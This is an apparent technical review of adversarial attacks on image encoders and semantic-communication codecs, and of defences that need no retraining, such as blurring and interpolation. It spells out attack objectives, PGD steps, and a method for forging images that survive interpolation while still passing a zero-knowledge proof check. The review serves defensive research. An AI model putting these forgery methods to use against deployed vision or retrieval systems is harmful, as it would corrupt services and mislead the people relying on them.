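# Defending image encoders and codecs against semantic adversarial attacks without retraining

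## What is an attack on image semantics, and which defences need no retraining?

An adversarial attack on image semantics is a small, deliberate change to a picture that a person barely notices, if at all, but that changes what a neural network computes about the picture's content. A photograph of a baseball player altered in this way still looks like a baseball player, but the network gives nearly the same output for it as for a photograph of a snowy mountain. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the modern form of the attack to 2013, when two research groups independently found that they could calculate such changes with gradient methods, which engineers also use to train networks.

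Some defences retrain the network so that its weights (the numbers it learned from data) become harder to exploit. Others leave the weights unchanged and instead blur or compress the picture before it enters the network, try to clean it, or run a short optimisation for each picture.

### Embeddings, encoders and codecs

A semantic encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, usually hundreds long, meant to capture what the image shows. This list is called an embedding, or a descriptor in papers on image retrieval (searching a collection for pictures that match a query). A good encoder gives two photographs of the same tower from different sides embeddings that point in nearly the same direction.

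"Direction" is meant literally here. An embedding is a vector, and the usual measure of semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

For the two-number embeddings a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For a and c = (−4, 3), the sum is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Doubling every entry of a would change neither similarity, because the length cancels out. Many systems scale all embeddings to length 1 beforehand, so the sum alone is the similarity.

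Much of the work on attacking and defending such encoders comes from semantic communication, a proposed way of running wireless networks. A conventional link is designed only to deliver the sender's bits accurately, without regard to what the message means, so it carries a good deal of data that the receiver has no use for (Meng, Gao et al., 2025, *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications*). In a semantic link, a learned model at the sender extracts a small amount of semantic information from the data, the radio link carries it, and the receiver recovers the intended meaning using knowledge that both ends share (Yang, Chen et al., 2023, *Secure Semantic Communications*). For example, a car company's street camera might transmit only the parts of the scene that show vehicles (Du, Wang et al., 2022, *Rethinking Wireless Communication Security in Semantic Internet of Things*).

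This efficiency allows a new kind of failure. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, a survey by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), stresses that a semantic system can get the meaning wrong even when every bit arrives intact. Encryption and error correction protect the bits between sender and receiver, but if someone tampers with an image before it is encoded, the system accurately transmits the wrong meaning.

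An encoder alone outputs an embedding. A codec adds a decoder, which either extracts the content or reconstructs the image. Yang and colleagues describe the standard design, the autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the data into far fewer numbers and a decoder recovers the original from them. Someone defending an encoder alone can degrade the image considerably before encoding it, provided the embedding is still correct, but the user of an image codec wants the image back. Attackers can also target the reconstruction in learned image compression, just as they target embeddings elsewhere.

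### What the attacker optimises

NIST defines targeted and untargeted attacks in terms of classifiers. A targeted attack tries to make the network output a specific wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Embeddings have no classes, so attacks on them are defined by similarity instead.

A targeted attack on an encoder involves three pictures. The carrier image is the one the attacker starts from (the baseball player). The target image is an unrelated picture whose embedding the attacker wants to imitate (the snowy mountain). The adversarial image is the result, and it should look like the carrier while its embedding lies next to the target's. Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain-aided Secure Semantic Communication for AI-Generated Content in Metaverse*, write the attacker's goal as a quantity to minimise:

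$$\left(1-h_x^{\top}h_{x_t}\right)+\lambda\,\|x-x_c\|^2$$

The first term shrinks as the embedding of the altered image x approaches that of the target x_t (both embeddings have length 1, so their product is their cosine similarity). The second term grows as x moves away from the carrier x_c, and λ sets its weight. Lin and colleagues set λ to 0 in their experiments, which removes the second term, so only the starting point and the limit of 100 small steps kept the image near the carrier.

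Du and colleagues describe two uses for such a forgery. If a company that builds virtual landscapes collects pictures of snowy mountains from outside devices and checks them by semantic similarity, an attacker could fill its database with pictures of baseball players. Someone who controls a network relay could also swap one picture for another without changing the semantic information that the receiver checks.

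An untargeted attack needs only a clean image and an altered version of it. The attacker minimises the cosine similarity between their embeddings, and the altered image's embedding can end up anywhere far from the clean one's.

Most attacks of either type work under a perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Researchers mainly measure this change with the L-infinity norm or the L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. With brightness running from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move a value of 100 to anywhere between 92 and 108, and change every other value in the picture by up to the same amount. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L2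 norm of about 12 on a scale where full brightness is 1. An attacker with that same L2 budget could instead turn about 49 pixels from black to white. Because the two budgets permit quite different pictures, a defence that copes with one may not cope with the other.

The standard recipe for spending a budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's usual yardstick. One step is

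$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

Here x is the clean image and x^t is the attacker's version after t steps. The loss L grows as the output of a network with weights θ gets further from the correct answer y. The sign (sgn) of the gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted budget 𝒮 around x back to its edge. For a targeted attack, L measures the distance to the target and the plus in front of α becomes a minus.

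Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture is widely applied to today's large encoders, but this is an extrapolation, since the experiments used handwritten digits and thumbnail-sized photographs.

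PGD can succeed with a small budget. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used it to attack DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, with a budget of 3/255 and 50 steps of about a quarter of one brightness level each. Accuracy on a classification task built on the encoder fell from 94.89% to zero. For image retrieval, they used the untargeted objective above, and mean average precision (a score for how well the search ranks the right pictures) fell from 84.46% to 0.46%.

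It is less clear whether semantic communication systems as a whole are this brittle. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) argues, from theory and experiments, that they can withstand adversarial perturbations better than classical systems, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The argument depends on the decoder being smooth, meaning that its output can change only a little per unit of change in its input, which limits the effect of a small perturbation. Because the paper compares communication systems with each other, its result offers little reassurance about a bare encoder like DINOv2, which has no such decoder and which PGD defeated completely.

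### Which way should the similarity move?

"Semantic similarity" is ambiguous unless one specifies which two images are compared. Whether high or low similarity counts as success depends on the attack.

A defence against a targeted attack should **lower** the similarity between the adversarial image and the target image, because the attacker has made them match, as with the baseball player and the mountain. Du and colleagues measured this similarity when they blurred both images, and it fell from 0.987 to 0.78. A defence against an untargeted attack should **raise** the similarity between the adversarial image and its own clean original, because the attacker has driven the two apart. In that case, 0.78 would be a partial recovery, and the defender would hope to see it rise.

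Lin and colleagues' terminology makes it easy to confuse the target image with the original. They call the target the "authentic" image, and report as a success that their defence cut the similarity between adversarial and authentic images by up to 30% (35% in the body of the paper). A reader would naturally take "authentic" to mean the untampered original of the attacked picture, and conclude that the defence made things worse. By the measure they chose, it did not, because their authentic image is the snowy mountain, and a defender wants the adversarial image to be less similar to it.

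Even then, breaking the match with the target does not necessarily restore the image's original meaning. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so it can move away from the mountain without getting closer to the baseball player. In the same experiments, the similarity between the adversarial image and its carrier also fell, by about 10%. Lower similarity to the target may be enough for a service that only has to reject forgeries, but a service that has to identify what the picture shows also needs the embedding to be similar to the clean carrier's.

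### What the attacker knows

The usual labels for what an attacker knows tend not to distinguish knowledge of the encoder from knowledge of the defence. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, black-box when the attacker has little or none and can at most submit queries, and grey-box for anything in between.

An oblivious attacker builds the adversarial image against the bare encoder, without accounting for the defence. This attacker may still have all of the encoder's weights, a combination some papers call "grey-box". An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and attacks the whole defended system. For example, if the defender blurs each image before encoding it, the adaptive attacker computes gradients through both the blur and the encoder to look for changes that still work after blurring. Belousov and colleagues test against both kinds of attacker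 and call the adaptive one "informed".

Whether a defence works often depends on how strong the attacker is, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which attacker it was measured against. NIST describes a long history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and it asks researchers to test new defences against adaptive attacks.

### Why leave the weights alone?

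The obvious way to defend a fragile network is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulate as a min-max problem. PGD searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training image, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. NIST lists adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective, but it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean images. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) also warn in *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks* that it may generalise poorly to attacks other than those used in training.

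Retraining is not really an option for many operators. Organisations now train one large encoder and reuse it, frozen, for tasks such as classification, search and depth estimation. This saves work but creates what Belousov and colleagues call a single point of failure. They attacked the frozen SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. The attack targeted only the encoder's output, without reference to any question. Accuracy on questions with open answers (neither yes-or-no nor a number) dropped from 77.12% to 51.79% under PGD, and to 32.70% under an attack designed to survive changes to the image. Retraining the encoder could fix this but cause other failures, because the language half of the model has learned to work with the current encoder's embeddings.

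Codecs are similarly difficult to retrain because the encoder and decoder have to match. An operator who retrains one may need to replace the other on every device that uses it, and where a standard fixes the codec, no single user can change it. Guo and colleagues add that retraining is expensive. Semantic models need powerful hardware and large labelled datasets, and engineers often tailor them to one task and one pair of devices, so the cost rises quickly as the network grows.

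A training-free defence changes no weights in the protected encoder or codec. The simplest kind transforms the input, for example by blurring it, applying JPEG compression or rounding colours to fewer levels. An operator can add this step in front of a deployed network without access to its internals. Purification tries to restore the image or its embedding to what it would have been without the attack, often using a second pretrained network, such as a diffusion model that has learned to remove noise from images. This still counts as training-free because the protected network is unchanged, although the second one had to be trained. A further option is to optimise the input or an intermediate result separately for each image at the time of use, which adds computing time for every image.

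## What did the first blurring experiments show?

In semantic communication, the blurring defence dates from 2022. It was meant to stop an attack developed for image search three years earlier, whose inventors had already used Gaussian blurring to make the attack more reliable. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve, whose standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, sets the width of the blur.

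### Searching for a tower with a flower

*Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) proposes a way to check whether a private photograph is circulating online without uploading it to a search engine, which may store it. The user uploads a different picture, such as a flower, altered so that the engine returns the results for the private photograph. The flower is the carrier image and the private photograph is the target image. The paper notes that a malicious user might instead alter the pictures in the engine's index, and leaves that as an open problem.

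A search engine of this type first resizes the image so that its longer side has a set length. A network then computes a grid of activations, with d numbers at each position, one per channel. A pooling step reduces each channel to a single number, such as its average or maximum over all positions. The vector of these d numbers, scaled to length 1, is the embedding.

An attacker may know the network but not the pooling step. Suppose a channel has four positions and the target gives the values 2, 2, 2, 2. An adversarial image that gives 0, 0, 0, 8 matches the target if the engine takes averages (2 in both cases), but not if it takes maxima (8 versus 2). Tolias and colleagues therefore designed three losses, each for a different level of attacker knowledge.

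The global descriptor loss, one minus the cosine similarity of the finished embeddings, suits an attacker who knows the pooling step. The activation tensor loss instead compares the two grids g entry by entry:

$$\ell_{\text{tens}}=\frac{\|g_x-g_{x_t}\|^2}{w\cdot h\cdot d}$$

Here w and h are the width and height of the grid. Identical grids produce identical embeddings, whatever pooling is used. But this loss also fixes where in the picture each activation occurs, so outlines of the target can show up in the adversarial image. Tolias and colleagues could reconstruct the target's content from the activations, which defeats the purpose of hiding it.

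The activation histogram loss is a compromise:

$$\ell_{\text{hist}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\|u(g_x,b)_i-u(g_{x_t},b)_i\|$$

The function u counts how many values in channel i are near each bin centre b, regardless of position. The values 0, 0, 0, 8 and 8, 0, 0, 0 have the same histogram, and therefore the same average and maximum.

The attacker can add the penalty λ‖x − x_c‖² to each loss to keep the adversarial image close to the carrier. Tolias and colleagues found that even with λ at 0, an optimisation that starts from the carrier settles much closer to the carrier than to the target, although the target itself would be a perfect match. In one test with λ at 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, the average similarity to the target was 0.990, 0.987, 0.956 and 0.767. The mean squared change to the picture fell from 0.0177 to 0.0008, on a scale where full brightness is 1. The square roots correspond to a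 typical change of about 34 brightness levels out of 255 when λ is 0 and about 7 when it is 10. A change of 34 levels is far more than a usual perturbation budget of 8/255 and is probably visible, but this mattered little for their purpose because the picture only had to conceal the target.

When the attacker knew the system, forged queries worked almost as well as real ones. On Revisited Paris, a standard collection of landmark photographs, a search engine built on the network AlexNet scored a mean average precision of 41.3% with the real queries and 41.1% to 41.3% with forged ones, depending on the loss function. When the engine used a pooling step for which the attacker had not optimised, the score fell by up to 4.4 points for queries forged with the global descriptor loss, and by less than one point for those forged with the histogram loss. The simplest version of the attack took about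 two seconds per image.

The attack hardly worked on a network that the attacker had not seen. Tolias and colleagues built forgeries against AlexNet and a second network together, then tried them on a third, VGG16. On Revisited Paris, VGG16 scored 54.0% with the real queries and 6.6% with the forged ones, so the forgeries retrieved almost nothing that the real queries did.

#### Blurring as part of the attack

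The attacker may also not know the size to which the engine will shrink the picture. This turned out to be a serious obstacle. Networks commonly shrink images by bilinear interpolation, and Tolias and colleagues noticed that different implementations of it gave different embeddings for the same picture. They traced the differences to fine detail, which is also where the adversarial change tends to sit. Their remedy was to blur inside the optimisation:

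$$\ell(x^{\hat{s}},x_t^{\hat{s}})+\lambda\|x-x_c\|^2$$

Here x^ŝ is the image after a Gaussian blur and a reduction to size s, and ℓ is any of the three losses. The attacker looks for a change that produces the match after blurring and shrinking. To cover unknown sizes, the attacker averages the loss over a set of sizes. The width of the blur, σ, is 0.3 times the ratio of the old size to the new, so an image that shrinks from 1,024 pixels to 512 gets a mild blur of 0.6 pixels.

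The benefit was clear when the engine worked at 512 pixels. The figures below show how far mean average precision with forged queries fell short of the score with real ones. The forgeries were built with the histogram loss against the network ResNet18.

| Image collection | Score with real queries | Shortfall, no blur in the attack | Shortfall, blur in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisited Oxford | 22.4 | 11.2 | 7.4 |
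| Revisited Paris | 49.7 | 20.7 | 11.9 |
| Holidays | 82.8 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Copydays | 82.1 | 20.6 | 11.3 |

At 768 pixels the blur helped on three of the four collections and hurt on Revisited Oxford. At full size it made little difference, except on Holidays, where it made the forgeries slightly worse.

Blurring was part of this attack from the start. Tolias and colleagues published a working method for building matches that hold up after a mild blur three years before anyone in semantic communication proposed blurring as protection. They were not trying to beat a blurring defence and did not test one.

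### One baseball player and one mountain

Du and colleagues devote most of their 2022 paper to eavesdropping. They compare encryption with two ways of protecting a radio signal and propose new measures of how often an eavesdropper succeeds. The blurring result takes up part of one paragraph near the end, under the heading of training-free defence. They published the paper in the magazine *IEEE Wireless Communications* in June 2023.

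After the attack, a person could still tell the altered baseball player from the snowy mountain at a glance. Du and colleagues attributed this to the attack changing only some of the pixels, and reasoned that a defence might use the mismatch between the encoder's output and what people see. When they blurred both pictures, the similarity between the embeddings fell from 0.987 to 0.78, which increased the angle between them from about 9 degrees to about 39.

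That is a substantial change, and it took almost no effort. But it is one measurement on one pair of pictures. Another carrier, target or encoder might have given 0.95 or 0.4, and the paper doesn't indicate which is more typical. Du and colleagues also don't report the width of the blur, so nobody can repeat the measurement exactly or judge how much of the picture survived.

The more serious gap is the lack of a baseline for the 0.78 score. A service that collects mountain pictures needs to know how similar two genuine pictures of mountains are after the same blur. Suppose, for illustration, that such pairs score about 0.95. The service could then reject everything below 0.9 and catch the baseball player. But if genuine pairs score between 0.7 and 0.9, any threshold that rejects the forgery will also reject many genuine pictures. Du and colleagues give no scores for genuine pairs and propose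 no threshold, so they have not shown that blurring would improve the service's decisions.

It would also help to know how similar the baseball player and the mountain were before the attack, because encoders differ a good deal in how they score unrelated pictures. If this encoder gave the untouched pair 0.3, most of the forged similarity remained after the blur, but if it gave them 0.75, the blur removed nearly all of it.

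The attacker in this experiment was oblivious to the blur. Du and colleagues describe the attacker's loss as the cosine similarity between the two pictures, computed without the blur, and they did not test an attacker who expects it. They do not cite Tolias and colleagues, so they may not have known that such an attack existed.

They do not claim much. They call blurring a "possible" solution, describe the experiment as something they tried, and suggest that others look into further kinds of pre-processing. Their one pair of pictures is enough to justify running a proper experiment.

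### Interpolation instead of Gaussian blur

Lin and colleagues followed up within months. Their team included Hongyang Du, first author of the 2022 paper, and Dusit Niyato, a co-author, so their work is not an independent check.

Lin and colleagues imagine a company that builds a virtual copy of a road network from pictures that phones and cameras send in. A malicious device might send a picture of a flower whose embedding matches the Eiffel Tower's, and the company's image generator would then work from the wrong picture. The attack and its three losses come from Tolias and colleagues. As a defence, each device has to transform its picture by bilinear interpolation before sending it.

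Bilinear interpolation estimates the brightness at a point between four pixels from the brightness of those four:

$$f=(1-a)(1-b)f_{11}+a(1-b)f_{21}+(1-a)b\,f_{12}+ab\,f_{22}$$

The numbers a and b, between 0 and 1, give the horizontal and vertical position of the point. If the four pixels have values of 100, 120, 80 and 140, the point in the middle gets their average, 110. At a = b = 0 the formula returns the first pixel, 100. Interpolation therefore blurs only to the extent that the new pixels fall between the old ones, which depends on how much the image is enlarged or shrunk. Lin and colleagues do not report the scaling factor, but in a test of the blockchain part of their system they list file sizes of 275 KB for an attack image and 10 KB for an image after the defence. This suggests that their "blur" was mostly a drastic reduction in image size.

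The experiments used AlexNet on Revisited Paris. The paper gives the drop in similarity to the target image as up to 35% in the body but up to 30% in the abstract, and doesn't explain the difference. For comparison, the drop from 0.987 to 0.78 is 21%.

"Up to" refers to the best case, and Lin and colleagues do not give the average, the spread, or the number of image pairs. Like Du and colleagues, they report no similarity for honest pairs after the transformation. This omission matters more here because they do not make clear whether they transformed both pictures before comparing them. If they shrank only the adversarial one, some of the drop would have occurred with any picture. The 10% drop in similarity to the carrier might likewise mean that the transformation pushed the forgery further from its true content, or only that a small, coarse picture differs from a sharp one.

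The attack was also weaker than it could have been. Tolias and colleagues ran the activation tensor loss for 1,000 steps because it converges slowly. Lin and colleagues ran it for 100 and observed that it needed more. More importantly, they list only the basic losses, without the blurring and the averaging over image sizes that Tolias and colleagues had added so that forgeries would survive bilinear shrinking. Lin and colleagues therefore tested a resizing defence against the version of the attack that was not built to survive resizing. They cite Tolias and colleagues as inspiration for using image transformations to tell forged pictures from authentic ones, although that paper used blurring to help the attacker.

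The write-up has other mistakes that would make the experiments harder to reproduce. For example, it describes the optimiser as updating the network's weights, but the formula it gives for the attack is a search over images.

### What does the zero-knowledge proof cover?

Lin and colleagues saw that a malicious sending device might skip the blur, or alter the picture afterwards to restore the match. They therefore require each device to prove that it applied the transformation.

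A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement is that the picture the company received was made from some original by bilinear interpolation, and the private information is the original. Lin and colleagues first express the interpolation as a circuit, a fixed list of simple arithmetic operations. From the circuit, the device generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. It then computes a proof from the first key, the original and the transformed picture. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, checks the proof with the second key and outputs 1 to accept the picture or 0 to reject it.

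The scheme is meant to let an honest device always convince the company (completeness), give a device without a valid original a negligible chance of passing (soundness), and keep the company from learning anything about the original beyond what the transformed picture reveals (zero knowledge). In the tests, making a proof took longer than checking one, and the size of the picture made little difference.

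From soundness Lin and colleagues conclude that malicious devices "can hardly falsify semantic data". This does not follow. The proof guarantees that the device computed the interpolation correctly, but it places no condition on the picture that went in. Write f for the interpolation and h for the encoder. An attacker can prepare the input as follows:

$$x_a=\arg\min_x\;\left(1-h(f(x))^{\top}h(f(x_t))\right)$$

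This is the familiar targeted attack with f placed in front of the encoder. Each interpolated pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels with fixed weights, so gradients pass through f. The attacker then applies f to x_a as the rules require, makes a genuine proof, and sends the result with the proof. The smart contract outputs 1. Tolias and colleagues had already run a closely related optimisation in 2019. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the encoder, so the attacker has everything needed to do this.

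If the interpolation shrinks the picture, as the file sizes suggest, the proof may not rule out retouching afterwards. Suppose f halves the width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. The attacker can design any small picture, then make an "original" for it by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical pixels. Averaging each block gives back the small picture exactly, so the proof is valid. The company can't check the original for signs of this, because the zero-knowledge property hides the original from the company.

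Lin and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem earlier in the paper, where they write that malicious devices can keep adjusting an unrelated picture until it resembles the transformed data. They argue that recording and verifying each transformation is a practical solution because a device cannot transform its data an unlimited number of times. That might restrain an attacker who had to learn by submitting pictures and watching the result. But an attacker with a copy of the encoder can run all 100 steps, or 10,000, on a private computer and submit only the final picture.

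Another weakness is that Lin and colleagues have the devices generate the keys, even though the devices are the parties under suspicion. In many proof systems of this kind, whoever generates the keys can keep secret values that can be used to forge proofs, so users normally entrust that step to someone other than the prover.

The proof would be more useful if something fixed the original beforehand, such as a digital signature that the camera adds when it takes the picture. The company would then know that the input was a real photograph, but the signature would provide most of the protection and the blur would hardly be needed. Without a signature, the company could get the same protection that blurring gives by shrinking each picture itself on arrival. The proof is useful mainly when the original has to stay on the device, for privacy or to save bandwidth.

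### How later papers cite the results

In *Semantic Communication Networks Empowered Artificial Intelligence of Things*, a survey of security in semantic communication, Wang (2024) writes that Du and colleagues used Gaussian blurring in the 2022 experiment to reduce the similarity "between the original and adversarial images". The similarity scores of 0.987 and 0.78 both compare the altered baseball player with the target, the snowy mountain, but a reader would take "original" to mean the untouched baseball player. Lower similarity to that image would count against the defence.

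The mistake is easy to make, because Du and colleagues write only of "both images", and the reader has to work out from the figure which two they mean. Wang also presents the defence as a way to extract the picture's content accurately. Du and colleagues had hoped it would do that, but they did not measure it. They would have needed to compare the blurred forgery with a clean picture of the baseball player, and they report no such comparison.

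Wang similarly reports the 2023 result, writing that the simulations show the scheme is effective at telling authentic pictures from adversarial ones. Lin and colleagues measured a drop in similarity, but did not measure how often the scheme decided correctly or incorrectly. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) also describes the proof as a way to distinguish adversarial data from authentic data. It separately objects that existing defences, many of which depend on outside systems of trust, rarely deal with attacks on the transmitted representation itself, but it does not mention the gap before the blur.

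Blurring gets little attention in other surveys. Guo and colleagues cite the 2022 paper for its measure of eavesdropping. They also list it among works that support adversarial training, which Du and colleagues discussed but did not test. One defence that Meng and colleagues describe involves retraining. It generates altered samples whose meaning is as far as possible from the original's, then trains the model to close that distance.

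As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of either blurring result. In their survey from that year, Zhang and colleagues cite 224 works but neither the 2022 paper nor the 2023 one, even though Niyato is an author of all three. They do cover input transformations as a general class of defence, drawing on research into image classifiers, and warn that such defences often fail when the attacker optimises against them.

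## Why does blurring break a match that an attacker has built?

A Gaussian blur hardly changes a sky that brightens gradually towards the horizon, but it erases a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of gradual variation, so if an attacker's change is mostly fine detail, blurring will remove it and leave most of the photograph.

This is the usual explanation, and it is probably right for many attacks, but researchers disagree about how fine adversarial changes are. Mirroring a picture can also undo an attack, although it removes no detail, so losing detail can't be the only thing that breaks the match.

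### How blurring treats coarse and fine detail

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average along its row, with weights of about 40% for the pixel itself, 24% for each direct neighbour and 5% for each pixel two steps away. If an attacker has raised and lowered alternate pixels by 8 brightness levels, these changes almost cancel in the average, leaving only about 0.1 of a level. Blurring has little effect on a change that rises and falls smoothly over 20 pixels, because neighbouring pixels are changed by nearly the same amount.

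Spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats per pixel, makes this precise. The alternating pattern has a frequency of 0.5, the finest that a row of pixels can hold, and the 20-pixel wave has a frequency of 0.05. Any picture is a sum of such waves, with different frequencies, heights and directions. A Gaussian blur leaves each wave in place and multiplies its height by

$$G(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

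With σ = 1, about 95% of a pattern at 0.05 cycles per pixel survives, 29% at 0.25, and under 1% at 0.5. The formula is for a continuous bell curve, but a digital blur samples the curve at whole pixels and leaves about 1.4% of the finest pattern, as in the example above. Since σ and f appear only as a product, doubling the width of the blur has the same effect as doubling the frequency, so with σ = 2, under 1% of the pattern at 0.25 survives.

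Blurring does little damage to natural images because most of their energy is at low frequencies, as *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. But networks can also use fine detail. In the same paper, classifiers were trained and tested on heavily filtered pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Their accuracy was above 30% when only coarse blobs of colour were left, and about 50% when only fine detail was left, so faint that people could hardly see it. An attacker can therefore influence a network through detail that people overlook.

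### What happens to the embedding

Write h for the encoder, x for the carrier image and δ for the attacker's change. For a small change, the encoder behaves approximately like a linear function:

$$h(x+\delta)\approx h(x)+J\delta$$

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the embedding changes per unit change in each colour value. The product Jδ is the shift that takes the embedding from the carrier towards the target. Blurring, written B, acts separately on the picture and on the change, because a weighted average of a sum is the sum of the weighted averages:

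$$h(B(x+\delta))\approx h(Bx)+J_B\,B\delta$$

Here J_B is the Jacobian at the blurred carrier. The first term stays close to h(x) if the encoder can still recognise the blurred carrier. The second term shrinks if blurring removes the patterns that produced the shift.

How much blurring shrinks the shift towards the target depends on both the encoder and the perturbation. The total shift is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the encoder's sensitivity at that frequency times the amount of perturbation there. If J_B is close to J, blurring multiplies each term by G(f). Removing fine detail that the encoder isn't sensitive to would not affect the match.

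An attacker with an L2 budget against a linear encoder does best by changing the image most at the frequencies where the encoder is most sensitive. Each frequency then contributes to the match in proportion to the square of the encoder's sensitivity there. Because blurring removes fine detail, it works best on an encoder that responds strongly to fine detail.

In *ZeroPur*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) follow the change through the network layer by layer. At each layer, the gradient multiplies the error from the previous layer, and a second-order term adds to it. They say the network amplifies the perturbation, but their formula also allows it to shrink, depending on the weights. They considered several simple transformations, including greyscale conversion and colour changes, and singled out blurring because it moved adversarial embeddings roughly towards the clean ones, though not all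 the way. They illustrate this on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, but such a map can distort distances and directions.

### How much of the shift is left at 0.78?

A toy calculation shows what the fall from 0.987 to 0.78 in the 2022 experiment could mean. Suppose the carrier's embedding is (1, 0) and the target's is (0, 1), so their similarity is 0. The attack adds a shift of length s straight towards the target. The result is (1, s), and its similarity to the target is

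$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

To reach a similarity of 0.987, the shift must be about 6.1 times the length of the carrier's embedding. A similarity of 0.78 requires a shift of only about 1.25 times that length, so in this model blurring removes about 80% of the shift.

| Share of the shift left | Similarity to target | Angle to target | Similarity to carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 9° | 0.16 |
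| 50% | 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 39° | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 58° | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 73° | 0.96 |

The similarity to the target falls slowly at first. A blur that removes half of the shift lowers it by less than 0.04, which could easily look like no effect. At 0.78, the picture is still closer to the target than to the carrier. In this model, it becomes closer to the carrier only once the blur has removed about 84% of the shift.

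The calculation assumes that the carrier and target embeddings are at right angles, although real encoders often give unrelated pictures some similarity. It also assumes that blurring leaves both clean embeddings unchanged and shortens the shift without changing its direction. Finally, it assumes that the encoder stays linear over a shift six times as long as the embedding, which is unlikely for a deep network.

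The 80% figure also depends on the assumption that the attack adds to the carrier's embedding without cancelling any of it. If the attack instead turns the embedding from (1, 0) to (0.16, 0.987), keeping its length at 1, blurring has to remove only about 39% of the shift to bring the similarity down to 0.78. So the toy model shows how a modest-looking fall in similarity can result from a large loss of the shift, but it isn't enough to determine how large the loss actually was.

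We also can't tell from the result how fine the attacker's pattern was, because the experiment's blur width wasn't reported. If the whole perturbation had a single frequency and 20% of it survived, that frequency would be about 0.28 cycles per pixel for a blur width of σ = 1 and about 0.095 for σ = 3.

### Are adversarial changes mostly fine detail?

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea. Its spectra of clean and attacked pictures agree at low and middle frequencies but diverge at high ones, where the attacked pictures have irregular peaks. Plots of the perturbations alone show that common attacks concentrated their changes at high frequencies, although the strength and distribution of those changes varied considerably between attacks.

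The comparison of whole pictures is weaker evidence than the plot of the perturbations, because a photograph has so much energy at low frequencies that a small change there would hardly show. The same change at high frequencies would stand out.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, examined why attacks on CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, would favour fine detail. They measured how strongly the model's loss responds to each frequency and found large responses well into the middle and high range. They then restricted the attacker to one frequency band at a time and measured how far the embedding moved. Middle- and high-frequency changes moved it a lot, while low-frequency changes moved it little, especially with budgets below 4/255.

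They also found that the gradient for a stronger attack and the gradient for keeping the change at low frequencies pointed in partly opposite directions. An attacker who follows only the first will therefore tend to drift towards finer patterns. When they filtered out fine detail, the embeddings of attacked pictures changed abruptly, while those of clean pictures changed gradually.

#### The case against

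Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that adversarial perturbations are neither high-frequency nor low-frequency in general. They found that the frequencies in the perturbation that most affected a classifier's output were mostly high on CIFAR-10, but low to middle on ImageNet and a smaller version of it.

A training experiment by Maiya and colleagues suggests a reason. When they randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training pictures, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on the smaller ImageNet and 35% on the full ImageNet. The networks trained on larger pictures depended much more on coarse detail, so an attacker had more to gain by changing it.

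The high-frequency idea became popular because blurring and JPEG compression had some early success as defences, and people concluded that the attacks must consist of fine detail. Maiya and colleagues also call this reasoning a fallacy, partly because nobody can run the reverse test properly. Removing the low frequencies would remove most of the picture's content along with any low-frequency attack.

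Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, partly avoid this problem by swapping frequencies instead of removing them. They combined the low frequencies of a clean picture with the high frequencies of its attacked version, and vice versa. In a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy changed gradually as they moved the cutoff between low and high frequencies, which suggests the attack was spread over a range of frequencies rather than confined to one band.

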